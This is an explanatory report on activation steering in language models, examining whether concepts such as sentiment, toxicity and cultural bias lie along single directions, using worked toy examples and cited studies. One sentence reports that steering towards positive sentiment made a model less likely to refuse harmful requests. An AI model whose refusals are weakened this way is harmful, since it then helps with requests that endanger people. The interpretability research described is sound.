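# Single directions and distributed biases: the linearity assumption in steering language models

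## How a model's activations are read and changed

Activation steering methods change what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving the prompt and trained parameters unchanged. In the most common version, an engineer chooses a quality such as positive sentiment, finds one fixed list of numbers that represents it, and adds that list to the model's activations as it generates text. This method takes little compute and works well for some qualities. It assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes such a quality as a direction in the space of its activations, so that moving the activations along that direction strengthens the quality and moving them the opposite way weakens it.

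Sentiment and toxicity (roughly, insulting or abusive language) are the usual examples of traits that can be steered with a single vector. Cultural biases are said to spread over too many dimensions for a single vector to capture. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how a model processes text.

### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers, adds a code for the token's position in the text, and passes the result through a stack of layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on why steering sometimes fails, uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta. This model has 32 layers, and each token's list is 4,096 numbers long at every layer.

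Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. Each part computes a new list of numbers and adds it to the token's existing list, which has the same length. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

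The running total for one token at one layer is called the activation, or hidden state, and written h. It is a list of d numbers, and therefore a point in d-dimensional space. The activation depends on context. The token "bad" always starts from the same table entry, but after a few layers its activation in "not too bad, actually" can differ from its activation in "a bad film".

Everything in the stream arrives by addition. *SWEET* (2026), a paper on editing model weights, uses this property to work out how much each attention head or feed-forward neuron contributes along any chosen direction. Steering also fits this structure, since it adds an outside vector in the same form as the model's own contributions. The later layers are not linear, however, so doubling the added vector need not double the effect on the text. Braun suggests that a large vector may carry activations outside the range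 on which those layers were trained, making the text incoherent.

### Finding a direction

A direction is a vector u of length one. The position of an activation h along it is the dot product h·u, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. For example, if a model had only three numbers per token, with h = (2, 1, 5) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then h·u = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Because a single direction can combine several coordinates, as this one combines two, a concept can lie along one line without having its own neuron.

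A linear probe is one way to find u for a real concept. A researcher collects activations from labelled texts, say favourable and unfavourable reviews, and trains a classifier that computes w·h + b, where the vector w and the number b are learned from the labels. If the result is above zero, the classifier labels the text favourable. High accuracy on new texts means that the concept is readable along w, but only an intervention can show whether the model's later layers use that direction when they produce text.

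The other common way uses contrastive pairs, matched texts that differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. In one of Braun's examples the prompt offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars after a week. One copy ends with the letter for the immediate ten dollars, the other with the letter for the later hundred. Braun runs both copies through the model and records the activation at the answer letter in layer 13. He uses 250 such examples for each behaviour and subtracts one average from the other:

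v = mean(h+) − mean(h−)

h+ stands for the activations that show the behaviour (here, impatience) and h− for those that do not. Both copies contain the same question, so its contribution should mostly cancel. A single pair would also pick up the difference between the letters A and B, but if the letters swap roles from pair to pair, averaging removes that difference too.

Two pairs in the three-number model show the cancelling. Let the positive activations be (4, 5, 1) and (2, 3, 3), and their negative partners (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 2). The differences are (3, 5, −1) and (3, 3, 1). Their third coordinates are opposite, so they cancel in the average, v = (3, 4, 0). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction used above.

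Averaging removes only what varies independently of the concept. If every favourable review in the set were also longer than its partner, v would represent length as well as sentiment, however many pairs were averaged. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cautions that even if a concept is linear in the model, the direction recovered from limited contrastive data may also contain other factors that occurred alongside it.

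A variant replaces the average with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applies this variant to social bias, using pairs of texts such as "He is" and "She is" for gender, and "Black person" and "White person" for race. The procedure averages the final layer's activations over each text, subtracts one average from the other in each pair, takes the first principal component of the differences and scales it to length one. The resulting vector serves as the core axis of the bias.

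The first principal component and the difference of means each give exactly one vector whatever the data look like, except in the rare case where the average difference is zero. Even if the differences between pairs pointed in twenty unrelated directions, there would still be a first principal component. Extracting a "gender bias vector" is therefore no evidence that gender bias is one-dimensional.

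### Adding a direction and removing it

With a vector in hand, there are two basic interventions. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. Ablation, also known as erasure, removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h' = h − (h·u)u

With h = (2, 1, 5) again and v = (3, 4, 0), adding v once gives (5, 5, 5). This raises the position along u by 5, the length of v, from 2 to 7. Ablation instead subtracts 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from h, because h's position along u is 2. The result is (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose dot product with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Neither operation changes the third coordinate, because u is zero there.

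| Step | Activation | Position along u |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1, 5) | 2 |
| Steering, α = 1 | (5, 5, 5) | 7 |
| Steering, α = −1 | (−1, −3, 5) | −3 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6, 5) | 0 |

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount along u, so it preserves the differences between texts. Ablation sets every activation to zero along u, which removes those differences in that direction. If steering along u produces a behaviour, then u is sufficient to produce it. A behaviour that survives ablation must be produced by something other than u. Zero is not necessarily a neutral point. In the toy example, the positive texts average 5 along u and the negative texts average 0, so ablation makes every text look negative.

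Pushing a model's activations equally far in opposite directions can have unequal effects. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) built vectors for reflection, a model's tendency to re-examine faulty reasoning, in two small models. Pushing against reflection lowered accuracy on maths and code problems more than pushing towards it raised accuracy.

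Steering towards one concept can also change another. If a second concept in the three-number model lies along (1, 0, 0), adding v unintentionally moves the activation's position on that line from 2 to 5. The second concept would stay unchanged only if the two directions were at right angles. Researchers call this side effect entanglement, and it occurs here even though both concepts are perfectly linear. Braun cites a case in which steering a language model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

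### Where the assumption came from

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the current kind of language model. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple networks that gave each word one fixed vector. They repeated an earlier result in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". They then built a test of almost 20,000 such analogies. Among designs trained on the same data, the best on questions of meaning, such as capitals and currencies, got 55% right, and another got 64% right on questions of grammar. The scoring was strict, counting synonyms as mistakes, but the search excluded the words in the question, which made the right answer easier to find than the arithmetic alone suggests.

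Four years later, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) extended the evidence to a network that could generate text. They trained a recurrent network, a design that predates today's models, to predict the next character code in more than 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, yet one of the network's 4,096 units tracked sentiment so closely that a threshold on it classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. Holding the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote produced favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively, although the unfavourable ones sometimes contained a positive sentence.

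Researchers both probed and intervened on the same quantity with this "sentiment neuron", and it remains about the cleanest case on record. The conditions were also favourable. The network was trained only on product reviews, where whether the buyer liked the product is probably the most useful fact for predicting the next line. The direction also happened to coincide with a single unit, which is more than the linear hypothesis requires.

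*Shifting Perspectives* (2025) describes two early approaches to steering transformers, the design behind current language models. One group used classifiers to guide changes to the activations, and another searched for a suitable vector by optimisation, before the field turned to contrastive pairs. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, took the difference between the activations at one layer, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

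Injecting a similar vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1,600 numbers per token, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. Turner and colleagues used sentiment and toxicity as their main benchmarks and reported gains on both, and these two have been the standard examples since.

*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Andy Zou, Long Phan and colleagues, extended the research to concepts such as truthfulness, morality and emotion, and to what they called functions, such as lying and power-seeking. They divided the work into reading and control. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), they read a concept by prompting a model to consider how much of it a text contains, recording the activations, and fitting either a linear probe or principal components to them. Later work, according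 to Braun, returned to Turner's subtraction and averaged it over hundreds of pairs to get a cleaner estimate.

By 2026, papers were treating the hypothesis as background. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls it a "foundational assumption" of activation steering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) states it for concepts ranging from sentiment, which it classes as a simple attribute, to political ideology, but adds that its argument does not require the hypothesis to hold for every concept or model.

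The easy cases of activation steering have come to seem settled, as *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) shows. Its abstract describes steering as "effective for coarse attributes like sentiment or toxicity" and says that complex social behaviours, such as empathy and strategic politeness, are widely assumed to resist it. The paper tests that assumption but takes the effectiveness of steering for sentiment and toxicity as a premise.

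Chebrolu and colleagues' result should cast doubt on a neat division between simple and complex concepts. They located the layer and token positions that most influenced each behaviour and added a difference-of-means vector only there. Human raters gave the steered single replies in emotional dialogue 3.53 out of 5 overall, compared with 2.76 when the same vector was added everywhere and 2.54 with no steering. The researchers conclude that complex interpersonal behaviour is also approximately linear, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. The conditions had between 10 and 46 rated items each, no comparison over several turns of conversation reached significance, and a vector that improves empathy may capture a useful part of it while missing the rest.

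Doubts about single directions are strongest for culture. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries according to their answers to surveys about values. One vector moved a model both ways along an axis, depending on the sign of α, but the movement stopped growing at a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6, and steering along one axis also shifted the model on the other. These results don't prove that cultural values need many dimensions, because such entanglement also occurs between two perfectly linear concepts, as in the three-number model, and the effect of steering can level off for reasons unrelated to the number of directions.

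This report examines the claim that some concepts, with sentiment and toxicity as the standard examples, are single directions in a model's activation space, so one vector is enough to read and change them. The claim also includes the idea that cultural biases are not single directions, so one vector cannot capture them.

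## What "linear", "one-dimensional" and "distributed" mean

When researchers call sentiment "linear" in a language model, they may mean that the activations for matched texts always differ in the same direction, that a linear probe can read the sentiment from the activations, or that adding a vector to them changes the sentiment, and often they don't say which. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) sorts papers by how they use the term and finds that a substantial fraction assume the hypothesis to justify tools such as linear probes and steering vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family". Some versions are much stronger than others, and evidence for a weak one does not support a strong one.

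### Three senses of a linear representation

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three senses in which a concept can be represented linearly. In the subspace sense, the vector differences between words that differ only in the concept are all parallel, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". In the measurement sense, a linear probe gives the probability of each value of the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the model's representation changes the concept's value without changing other concepts.

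They connected the three by studying the model's last step, where the final activation h meets a stored vector γ for each word. The model scores each word by the dot product h·γ, takes exponentials and divides by their total to get probabilities. Dividing one probability by another cancels the total, which leaves

log(P(queen) / P(king)) = h·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If all male–female word differences point along one direction u, then h·u determines the log-odds of "queen" over "king", of "woman" over "man" and so on, up to a positive factor for each pair. The subspace sense therefore implies the measurement sense at this last step. A probe trained on ordinary text can also pick up concepts that correlate with its target. For example, a probe for French could learn to respond to maleness if the French texts in its training set were more often about men. The differences between translated words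 would not contain maleness.

In the intervention sense, the vector to add comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues proved that adding it raises the odds of the female word without changing the odds for any causally separable concept. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but a switch from English to French and a switch from English to Russian are not, because a word cannot switch to both languages at once.

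The vector used to read a concept is generally different from the vector used to change it. Park and colleagues showed that the two coincide under a redefined dot product, the causal inner product, which puts causally separable concepts at right angles. They had to choose a geometry because training does not determine one. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving the first coordinate of every final activation would change the angles between word vectors but leave every score and probability the same. The ordinary angle between two concept vectors therefore may not reflect how closely the concepts are related.

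The researchers then tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, countries and their capitals, and translations. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the difference between the words in a pair aligned with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The direction from French to Spanish also separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the male–female direction did not. With the prompt "Long live the", adding the male–female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

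This is good evidence for binary concepts that show up in the choice of a single word. But Park and colleagues did not cover the activations of intermediate layers, where engineers usually add steering vectors.

### Storing a feature and reading it

For intermediate layers, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separate linear representation from linear accessibility. A feature is any property of a text with a numerical value, such as how happy it is. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum in which each feature has its own vector a, multiplied by that feature's value z:

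h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector b whose dot product with h gives the feature's value to within a small error.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a feature for cats and another for happiness. If the representation vectors are (1, 0) for cats and (1, 1) for happiness, a text with a cat value of 2 and a happiness value of 3 has the activation (5, 3). The probe vector (1, −1) gives 5 − 3 = 2, the correct cat value, and (0, 1) gives 3, the correct happiness value. Both readings are exact, even though the two representation vectors are not at right angles, because each probe vector is at right angles to the other feature's representation vector.

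The distinction affects steering. Adding the cat representation vector gives (6, 3), which raises the cat value by 1 and leaves happiness at 3. Adding the cat probe vector gives (6, 2), which raises the cat value by 2 and lowers happiness by 1. A perfect probe for a concept can therefore be the wrong vector to add. The difference of means would recover the representation vector here if happiness was balanced between the two sets of texts.

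Linear representation can also hold where linear accessibility fails. For example, a model might have a single number per token, to which one feature adds 1 and another adds 2, with the two never occurring together. The activation is a linear sum of the features, but it can be 0, 1 or 2, and the first feature is present only at 1. No single threshold can separate 1 from both 0 and 2, though a non-linear rule such as "between 0.5 and 1.5" can.

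Garg and colleagues calculated how many more neurons a layer needs when its features must be read linearly. Suppose a layer must store m features, of which at most k are active in any one text. With non-linear reading, the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to k log(m/k). With linear reading, it grows roughly with k², so doubling the number of active features about quadruples the number of neurons needed instead of doubling it. Either way, a layer can store far more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

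### Some concepts or nearly all

The weak version of the hypothesis is that models encode some concepts as single directions, and the strong version is that they encode nearly all concepts this way. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the strong version as two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that an activation is a sum of these representations, with only a few active at a time.

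The 26 successes in LLaMA-2 and a good steering vector for sentiment both support the weak version, but neither makes it likely that cultural values also form a single direction. Proving that one concept is two-dimensional would refute the strong version, which covers every representation, but would not weaken the case for sentiment. An engineer who extracts one "culture vector" because the linear representation hypothesis is well supported is relying on the strong version, for which there is much less evidence.

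Another version of the linearity assumption allows a concept to have more than one dimension. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) calls this the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that all the information about a concept lies in some linear subspace. By the paper's own measure, erasing such subspaces removed most of the information about verbal number (singular or plural) and about some opinions in restaurant reviews.

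### What "distributed" can mean

A concept is distributed over neurons if its direction has sizeable entries in many coordinates. This is normal, and superposition makes it hard to avoid, since a layer with more features than neurons must use the same neurons for several features. Radford's sentiment neuron was an exception. A steering vector has an entry for every coordinate, so one vector may be enough to steer a bias spread over thousands of neurons.

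A concept is distributed over directions if its values span a subspace of two or more dimensions. One vector can then cover only part of the subspace, although two or three vectors may be enough.

In the remaining sense, the vector that produces the desired change depends on the context, so no fixed vector works for every input. Braun found something similar when he built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. Each prompt type may need its own vector. Alternatively, the vectors may all contain the same useful component, along with components specific to their prompts, in which case one direction would be enough. Braun suspects that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation to the behaviour.

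Entanglement is a separate matter because it always involves a second concept. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) distinguishes linearity, which explains why adding a concept's direction affects the output, from causal separability, an ideal case in which nothing else changes. An entangled concept can pass Park's subspace test but fails the intervention test, because Park and colleagues defined that test to require no side effects.

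### Two values, then three

Four small encodings show how these properties come apart. Each fits in a plane, so every activation has two coordinates.

| Encoding | Points | Dimensions spanned |
|---|---|---|
| Two values on a line | (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 |
| Three groups on a triangle | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) | 2 |
| Seven weekdays on a circle | one point every 51.4 degrees, starting at (1, 0) | 2 |
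| Exclusive-or | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) against (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2 |

Most steering methods assume the encoding on a line. For example, unfavourable reviews might be encoded at (−1, 0) and favourable ones at (1, 0). A probe can then classify a review by the sign of the horizontal coordinate alone. Adding (2, 0), the difference between the two points, turns an unfavourable activation into a favourable one. Ablating the horizontal direction moves both to (0, 0), which makes them indistinguishable.

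Now suppose three regions of the world, A, B and C, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with A at (1, 0), B at the upper left and C at the lower left. On the horizontal axis, A is at 1 and the other two are both at −0.5, so B and C can't be told apart. On the vertical axis all three are distinct, but A lies between B and C, as if it were a compromise between them. Every other line has one of these two problems, because if three points on a line are distinct, one of them must be between the other two.

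Linear probes still work well on the triangle. A horizontal position above 0.25 identifies A, and similar thresholds along two other directions identify B and C. Three probes can therefore be perfectly accurate even when no single direction captures the concept.

One vector can push a model towards a chosen region from any starting point, but adding or subtracting it cannot select freely among three regions. The step from A to B is (−1.5, 0.87). Added to C, it leads to (−2, 0), which is equally far from B and C. The vector from the centre of the triangle to B, (−0.5, 0.87), works better. Suppose the model picks the region whose corner has the largest dot product with the activation. Adding this vector twice then makes the model pick B whether it started at A or C. Subtracting it twice from the activation for a text about B moves the model away from B but leaves A and C exactly tied.

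Ablation also has to remove both directions to erase the distinction among all three regions. If an engineer removes only the horizontal direction, the three regions remain at different heights. Removing only the vertical direction merges B and C but leaves A apart.

### How many dimensions a category needs

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) generalised the triangle in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. A category with values such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile has no pair of opposites to subtract, so they gave each value, such as "is a bird", a vector with a length as well as a direction. They then represented the category as the shape whose corners are those vectors.

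According to a theorem on their conference poster, the vectors for k values form a simplex of k − 1 dimensions, provided that for any split of probability among the values, some context makes the model produce it. A simplex is a segment for two values, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The model's last step suggests why a line is too small for three values. If one word's vector lay between two others on a line, its score would always lie between theirs, so that word could never be the most likely of the three. This constraint need not hold in intermediate layers, because non-linear layers after them could still pick out the middle value.

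The evidence is more disputed than the theorem. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning, and tested the theory on the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the plots for Gemma with nonsensical categories and with random, untrained word vectors. Simplices appeared in both cases. A few unrelated points in a space of 2,048 dimensions will nearly always form one.

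Kiho Park replied that the team had since added baselines. In these, the right angles between levels of the hierarchy remained for the real words under a control that removed them for shuffled words, which answers part of the criticism. He also defended the definition used for simplices, which gives each value a vector with a magnitude, but conceded that real words scatter somewhat around the corners. The plots are therefore weak evidence about what a model learned.

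Other work also supports this shape. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work in which the final layer of classification networks moves categories to the corners of a simplex, and later work that extends the result to language models. Still, although k unordered values can require k − 1 dimensions, a model may use fewer if the values have some structure.

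### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues found the seven weekdays arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions, whereas a simplex would take six. In a toy version, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), and the other days follow at equal steps around the circle. A linear probe can still identify any one day. For example, only Monday has a horizontal coordinate above 0.8. But no single direction puts the days in order. Along the horizontal axis, Tuesday has the same coordinate as Sunday, Wednesday the same as Saturday, and Thursday the same as Friday.

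Adding a fixed vector can't move every day on this circle one day later. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives a point whose angle lies between Thursday's and Wednesday's, so Thursday moves backwards. But a large enough push towards Tuesday's point would bring any day close to Tuesday's angle. Ablating the horizontal direction leaves all seven days at different heights, so a non-linear reader could still distinguish them.

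Engels and colleagues distinguish circles like this one from concepts that merely combine simpler ones. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A location on a map is reducible because latitude and longitude are roughly independent. A dog's breed is also reducible if each breed has its own corner of a simplex, because only one breed is active at a time. The triangle of regions is reducible too, but an engineer would still need two directions to control it, so failing to find irreducible features does not show that one vector is enough.

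To find candidates, the researchers clustered sparse autoencoder features, which are directions found by a network trained to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. They then scored each cluster for irreducibility. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Real data rarely fits the strict definition exactly, so the scores measure degrees of irreducibility.

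A model may not use a circle that appears in a plot of its activations. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues therefore intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 31 and 29 of these questions, and 125 and 143 of 144 similar questions about months. They located the plane containing the circle, moved the activation to another day's point in that plane, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the models towards the answer for the new day almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about that day, so the plane was nearly sufficient to represent the starting day in this calculation.

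Further tests on Mistral showed that the angle mattered, as a circular code would require. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" also fell slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" ones towards Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features like this, and could not tell whether they are rare or the method missed them. Weekdays have an obvious cyclic order, so they give little reason to think that cultural values form circles or any other irreducible shape.

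Engels and colleagues regard the circle as linear because it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and as non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. A concept can therefore be linear without being one-dimensional. Researchers can still use linear algebra to read or erase such a concept, with a plane in place of a line. Estimating the number of dimensions in a real model is a separate problem.

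### When no direction separates the values

The exclusive-or pattern violates more than the restriction to one dimension. An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose the horizontal coordinate is 1 for a formal setting and −1 for a casual one, and the vertical coordinate is 1 for a formal greeting and −1 for a casual one. The greeting is out of place when exactly one of the setting and the greeting is formal, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and it fits at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

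Both classes have their average at (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and contrastive pairs yield no steering vector. A trained linear probe can't separate the classes either, because w·h + b averages to b in both and so can't be positive for every case in one class and negative for every case in the other. The best linear probe still gets three of the four cases right, so 75% accuracy is less encouraging than it looks.

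No fixed vector can correct the greetings either. In a formal setting, adding (0, 2) corrects a casual greeting by making it formal, while in a casual setting, adding (0, −2) corrects a formal greeting by making it casual. This is the clearest example of a concept distributed over contexts. A method that first checked the setting and then added the vector for that setting would succeed.

Ablating the horizontal direction leaves suitable and unsuitable greetings on the same two points, (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the distinction between them disappears. Yet the horizontal direction encodes only the setting, which is one of two facts that the model has to combine. Someone who saw a behaviour vanish after ablating one direction might therefore wrongly conclude that the behaviour lay along it.

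Whether a concept is linear also depends on the layer. A later layer could multiply the two coordinates and store the product as a third coordinate, which would be 1 for suitable greetings and −1 for unsuitable ones. A single direction would then separate the classes in that layer, and a single vector could move an activation from one class to the other.

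## How the number of dimensions is measured

Researchers estimate how many dimensions a concept needs in four main ways. They measure the spread of activation differences between contrastive pairs, compare averages of those differences, erase directions until a probe fails, or steer with one vector and watch the behaviour. The estimates can differ widely. One erasure method removed 35 directions to hide gender in a set of word vectors from linear classifiers, while another did about as well on the same vectors by removing one. The tests measure different things, and the design of some tests partly determines the answer before any data is examined.

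### Spread around the average

Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. It also gives each direction's share of the total variance. If a bias pushed activations along a single line by varying amounts, the first component would account for nearly all of the variance.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, ran this test on language models that grade answers from 1 to 10. They studied biases in grading, not stereotypes about social groups. For example, a model may lower its grade for an unchanged answer when an added note claims that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. One of the seven cues they tested mentions the social group of the answer's author, but the outcome measured is still the grade. They kept the cases in which a cue clearly changed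 the grade and subtracted the activation without the cue from the activation with it, at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Components kept | Share of variance across five types of bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39–47% |
| 3 | 71–79% |
| 5 | 83–89% |
| 10 | 92–95% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that their "bias direction" is shorthand for the main axis of a subspace of three to five dimensions. That number depends on how much of the variance the subspace has to explain. Three components are enough to explain 70%, but explaining 90% takes more than five for every type of bias.

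The result can also change greatly depending on whether the average difference is subtracted first. Principal component analysis subtracts it before looking for directions, while the related singular value decomposition can skip that step, as Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. The two differences in the three-number model were (3, 5, −1) and (3, 3, 1), with an average of (3, 4, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), so all the variance lies along (0, 0.71, −0.71), about 56 degrees away from the average difference. Without the subtraction, the leading direction is within 3 degrees of the average difference and accounts for 95% of the total squared length.

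Centred variance therefore describes how the pairs deviate from their average. A concept that shifted every activation by the same vector would have no centred variance, even though it would be ideal for steering. The percentages in the table also leave out the average shift. In Xu's data, the average shift and the leading component pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.94 (the cosine is the dot product of two vectors of length one, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). Including the average shift would probably raise the leading component's share.

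The measured number of dimensions includes any variation between pairs, whether or not it is part of the concept. For example, if a note about reviewers changes the activations differently after a maths question than after a medical one, the analysis may need an extra component to capture that difference, even if the note affects the grade only along a single direction.

Even the main direction depends on how one computes it. Xu and colleagues compared six methods. Three summarised the shifts, for example by their average, and three found the boundary between unbiased activations and strongly biased ones. Directions from methods of the same kind had cosines of 0.91 or more with each other, but those from different kinds had cosines of only 0.55 to 0.65. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of around 0.016, so the directions from the two kinds of method are clearly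 related. They still differ by more than 45 degrees, much like the probe and representation vectors in the cat and happiness example.

### Why averages agree when single differences don't

The projection share is a more direct measure of how well one direction describes a concept. For the activation difference Δ of one pair and a direction u of length one, it is

s = (Δ·u)² / (Δ·Δ)

In the three-number model, the difference (3, 5, −1) has a position of 5.8 along u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a squared length of 35, so s = 5.8²/35 = 0.96. This means u accounts for almost all of the difference. A single direction accounts for much less of the differences in real models. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) found median shares of only 0.17 to 0.30 for sentiment, although averages over many pairs had cosines of 0.95 or more with the shared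 direction.

Both findings can hold at once. Suppose that every difference has length one and consists of two parts. The shared part lies along u and has squared length s. The remainder has squared length 1 − s, is at right angles to u, and points in an unrelated direction for each pair. Averaging n differences keeps the shared part at its full length, √s, while the remainders partly cancel, so that the squared length of their average is about (1 − s)/n. The cosine between the averaged difference and u is then about

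√s / √(s + (1 − s)/n) = 1 / √(1 + (1 − s)/(sn))

For s = 0.2 and n = 33, the fraction (1 − s)/(sn) is 0.8/6.6 = 0.12, which gives a cosine of 0.94. But any single difference has a cosine of √0.2 = 0.45 with u. Four fifths of its squared length lies in other directions, so removing u would leave 89% of its length.

| Projection share of each pair | Cosine for 1 pair | Average of 33 pairs | Average of 250 pairs |
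|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Braun used 250 pairs for each behaviour. With that many pairs, even a direction that accounts for 2% of each difference would dominate the average. Agreement between two averages is good evidence that the pairs share some direction, but it gives almost no indication of how much of the concept lies along it.

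The remainders cancel only if they are unrelated. If the 33 pairs covered three topics, with 11 pairs each and the same remainder throughout a topic, the average would be no better than an average of three pairs, and its cosine with u would fall to about 0.65. If all 33 pairs had the same remainder, averages from two halves of the data would agree perfectly, but both would differ from u by the same amount.

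A low projection share doesn't prove that a concept has extra dimensions either. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average about 0.02% of a vector's squared length, so a share of 20% is about 800 times what chance would give. Much of the remainder may also be unrelated to the concept. "The soup was delicious" and "the soup was vile" differ in their last word as well as their sentiment, and the model has to represent that word too. To treat the remainder as part of the concept, a researcher has to show that it follows a pattern in new pairs, or that changing it changes how the concept appears in the output.

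### Erasing directions until a probe fails

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute, removes the direction the classifier used, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on vectors for thousands of words that lean male or female. A linear classifier initially separated the two groups with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy had fallen to 49.3% after 35 rounds. The researchers concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace, whereas earlier work had relied on one or a few.

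The number of rounds reflects the procedure as well as the concept. In the two-number model from the last section, a text about cats adds (1, 0) to the activation and a happy text adds (1, 1). Take one text of each kind:

| Text | Activation | Probe direction removed | Mean difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cat, unhappy | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| No cat, happy | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
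| Cat, unhappy | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Cat, happy | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) |

The classifier that separates cat texts from the others by the widest margin uses the direction (1, −1) and classifies all four activations correctly. Ablating that direction moves the activations onto a diagonal line, where a new classifier can still get three of the four right. A second round of ablation removes the diagonal too and moves every activation to (0, 0), so a classifier can no longer detect either cats or happiness. INLP therefore removes two directions for a concept that the model stores with one vector.

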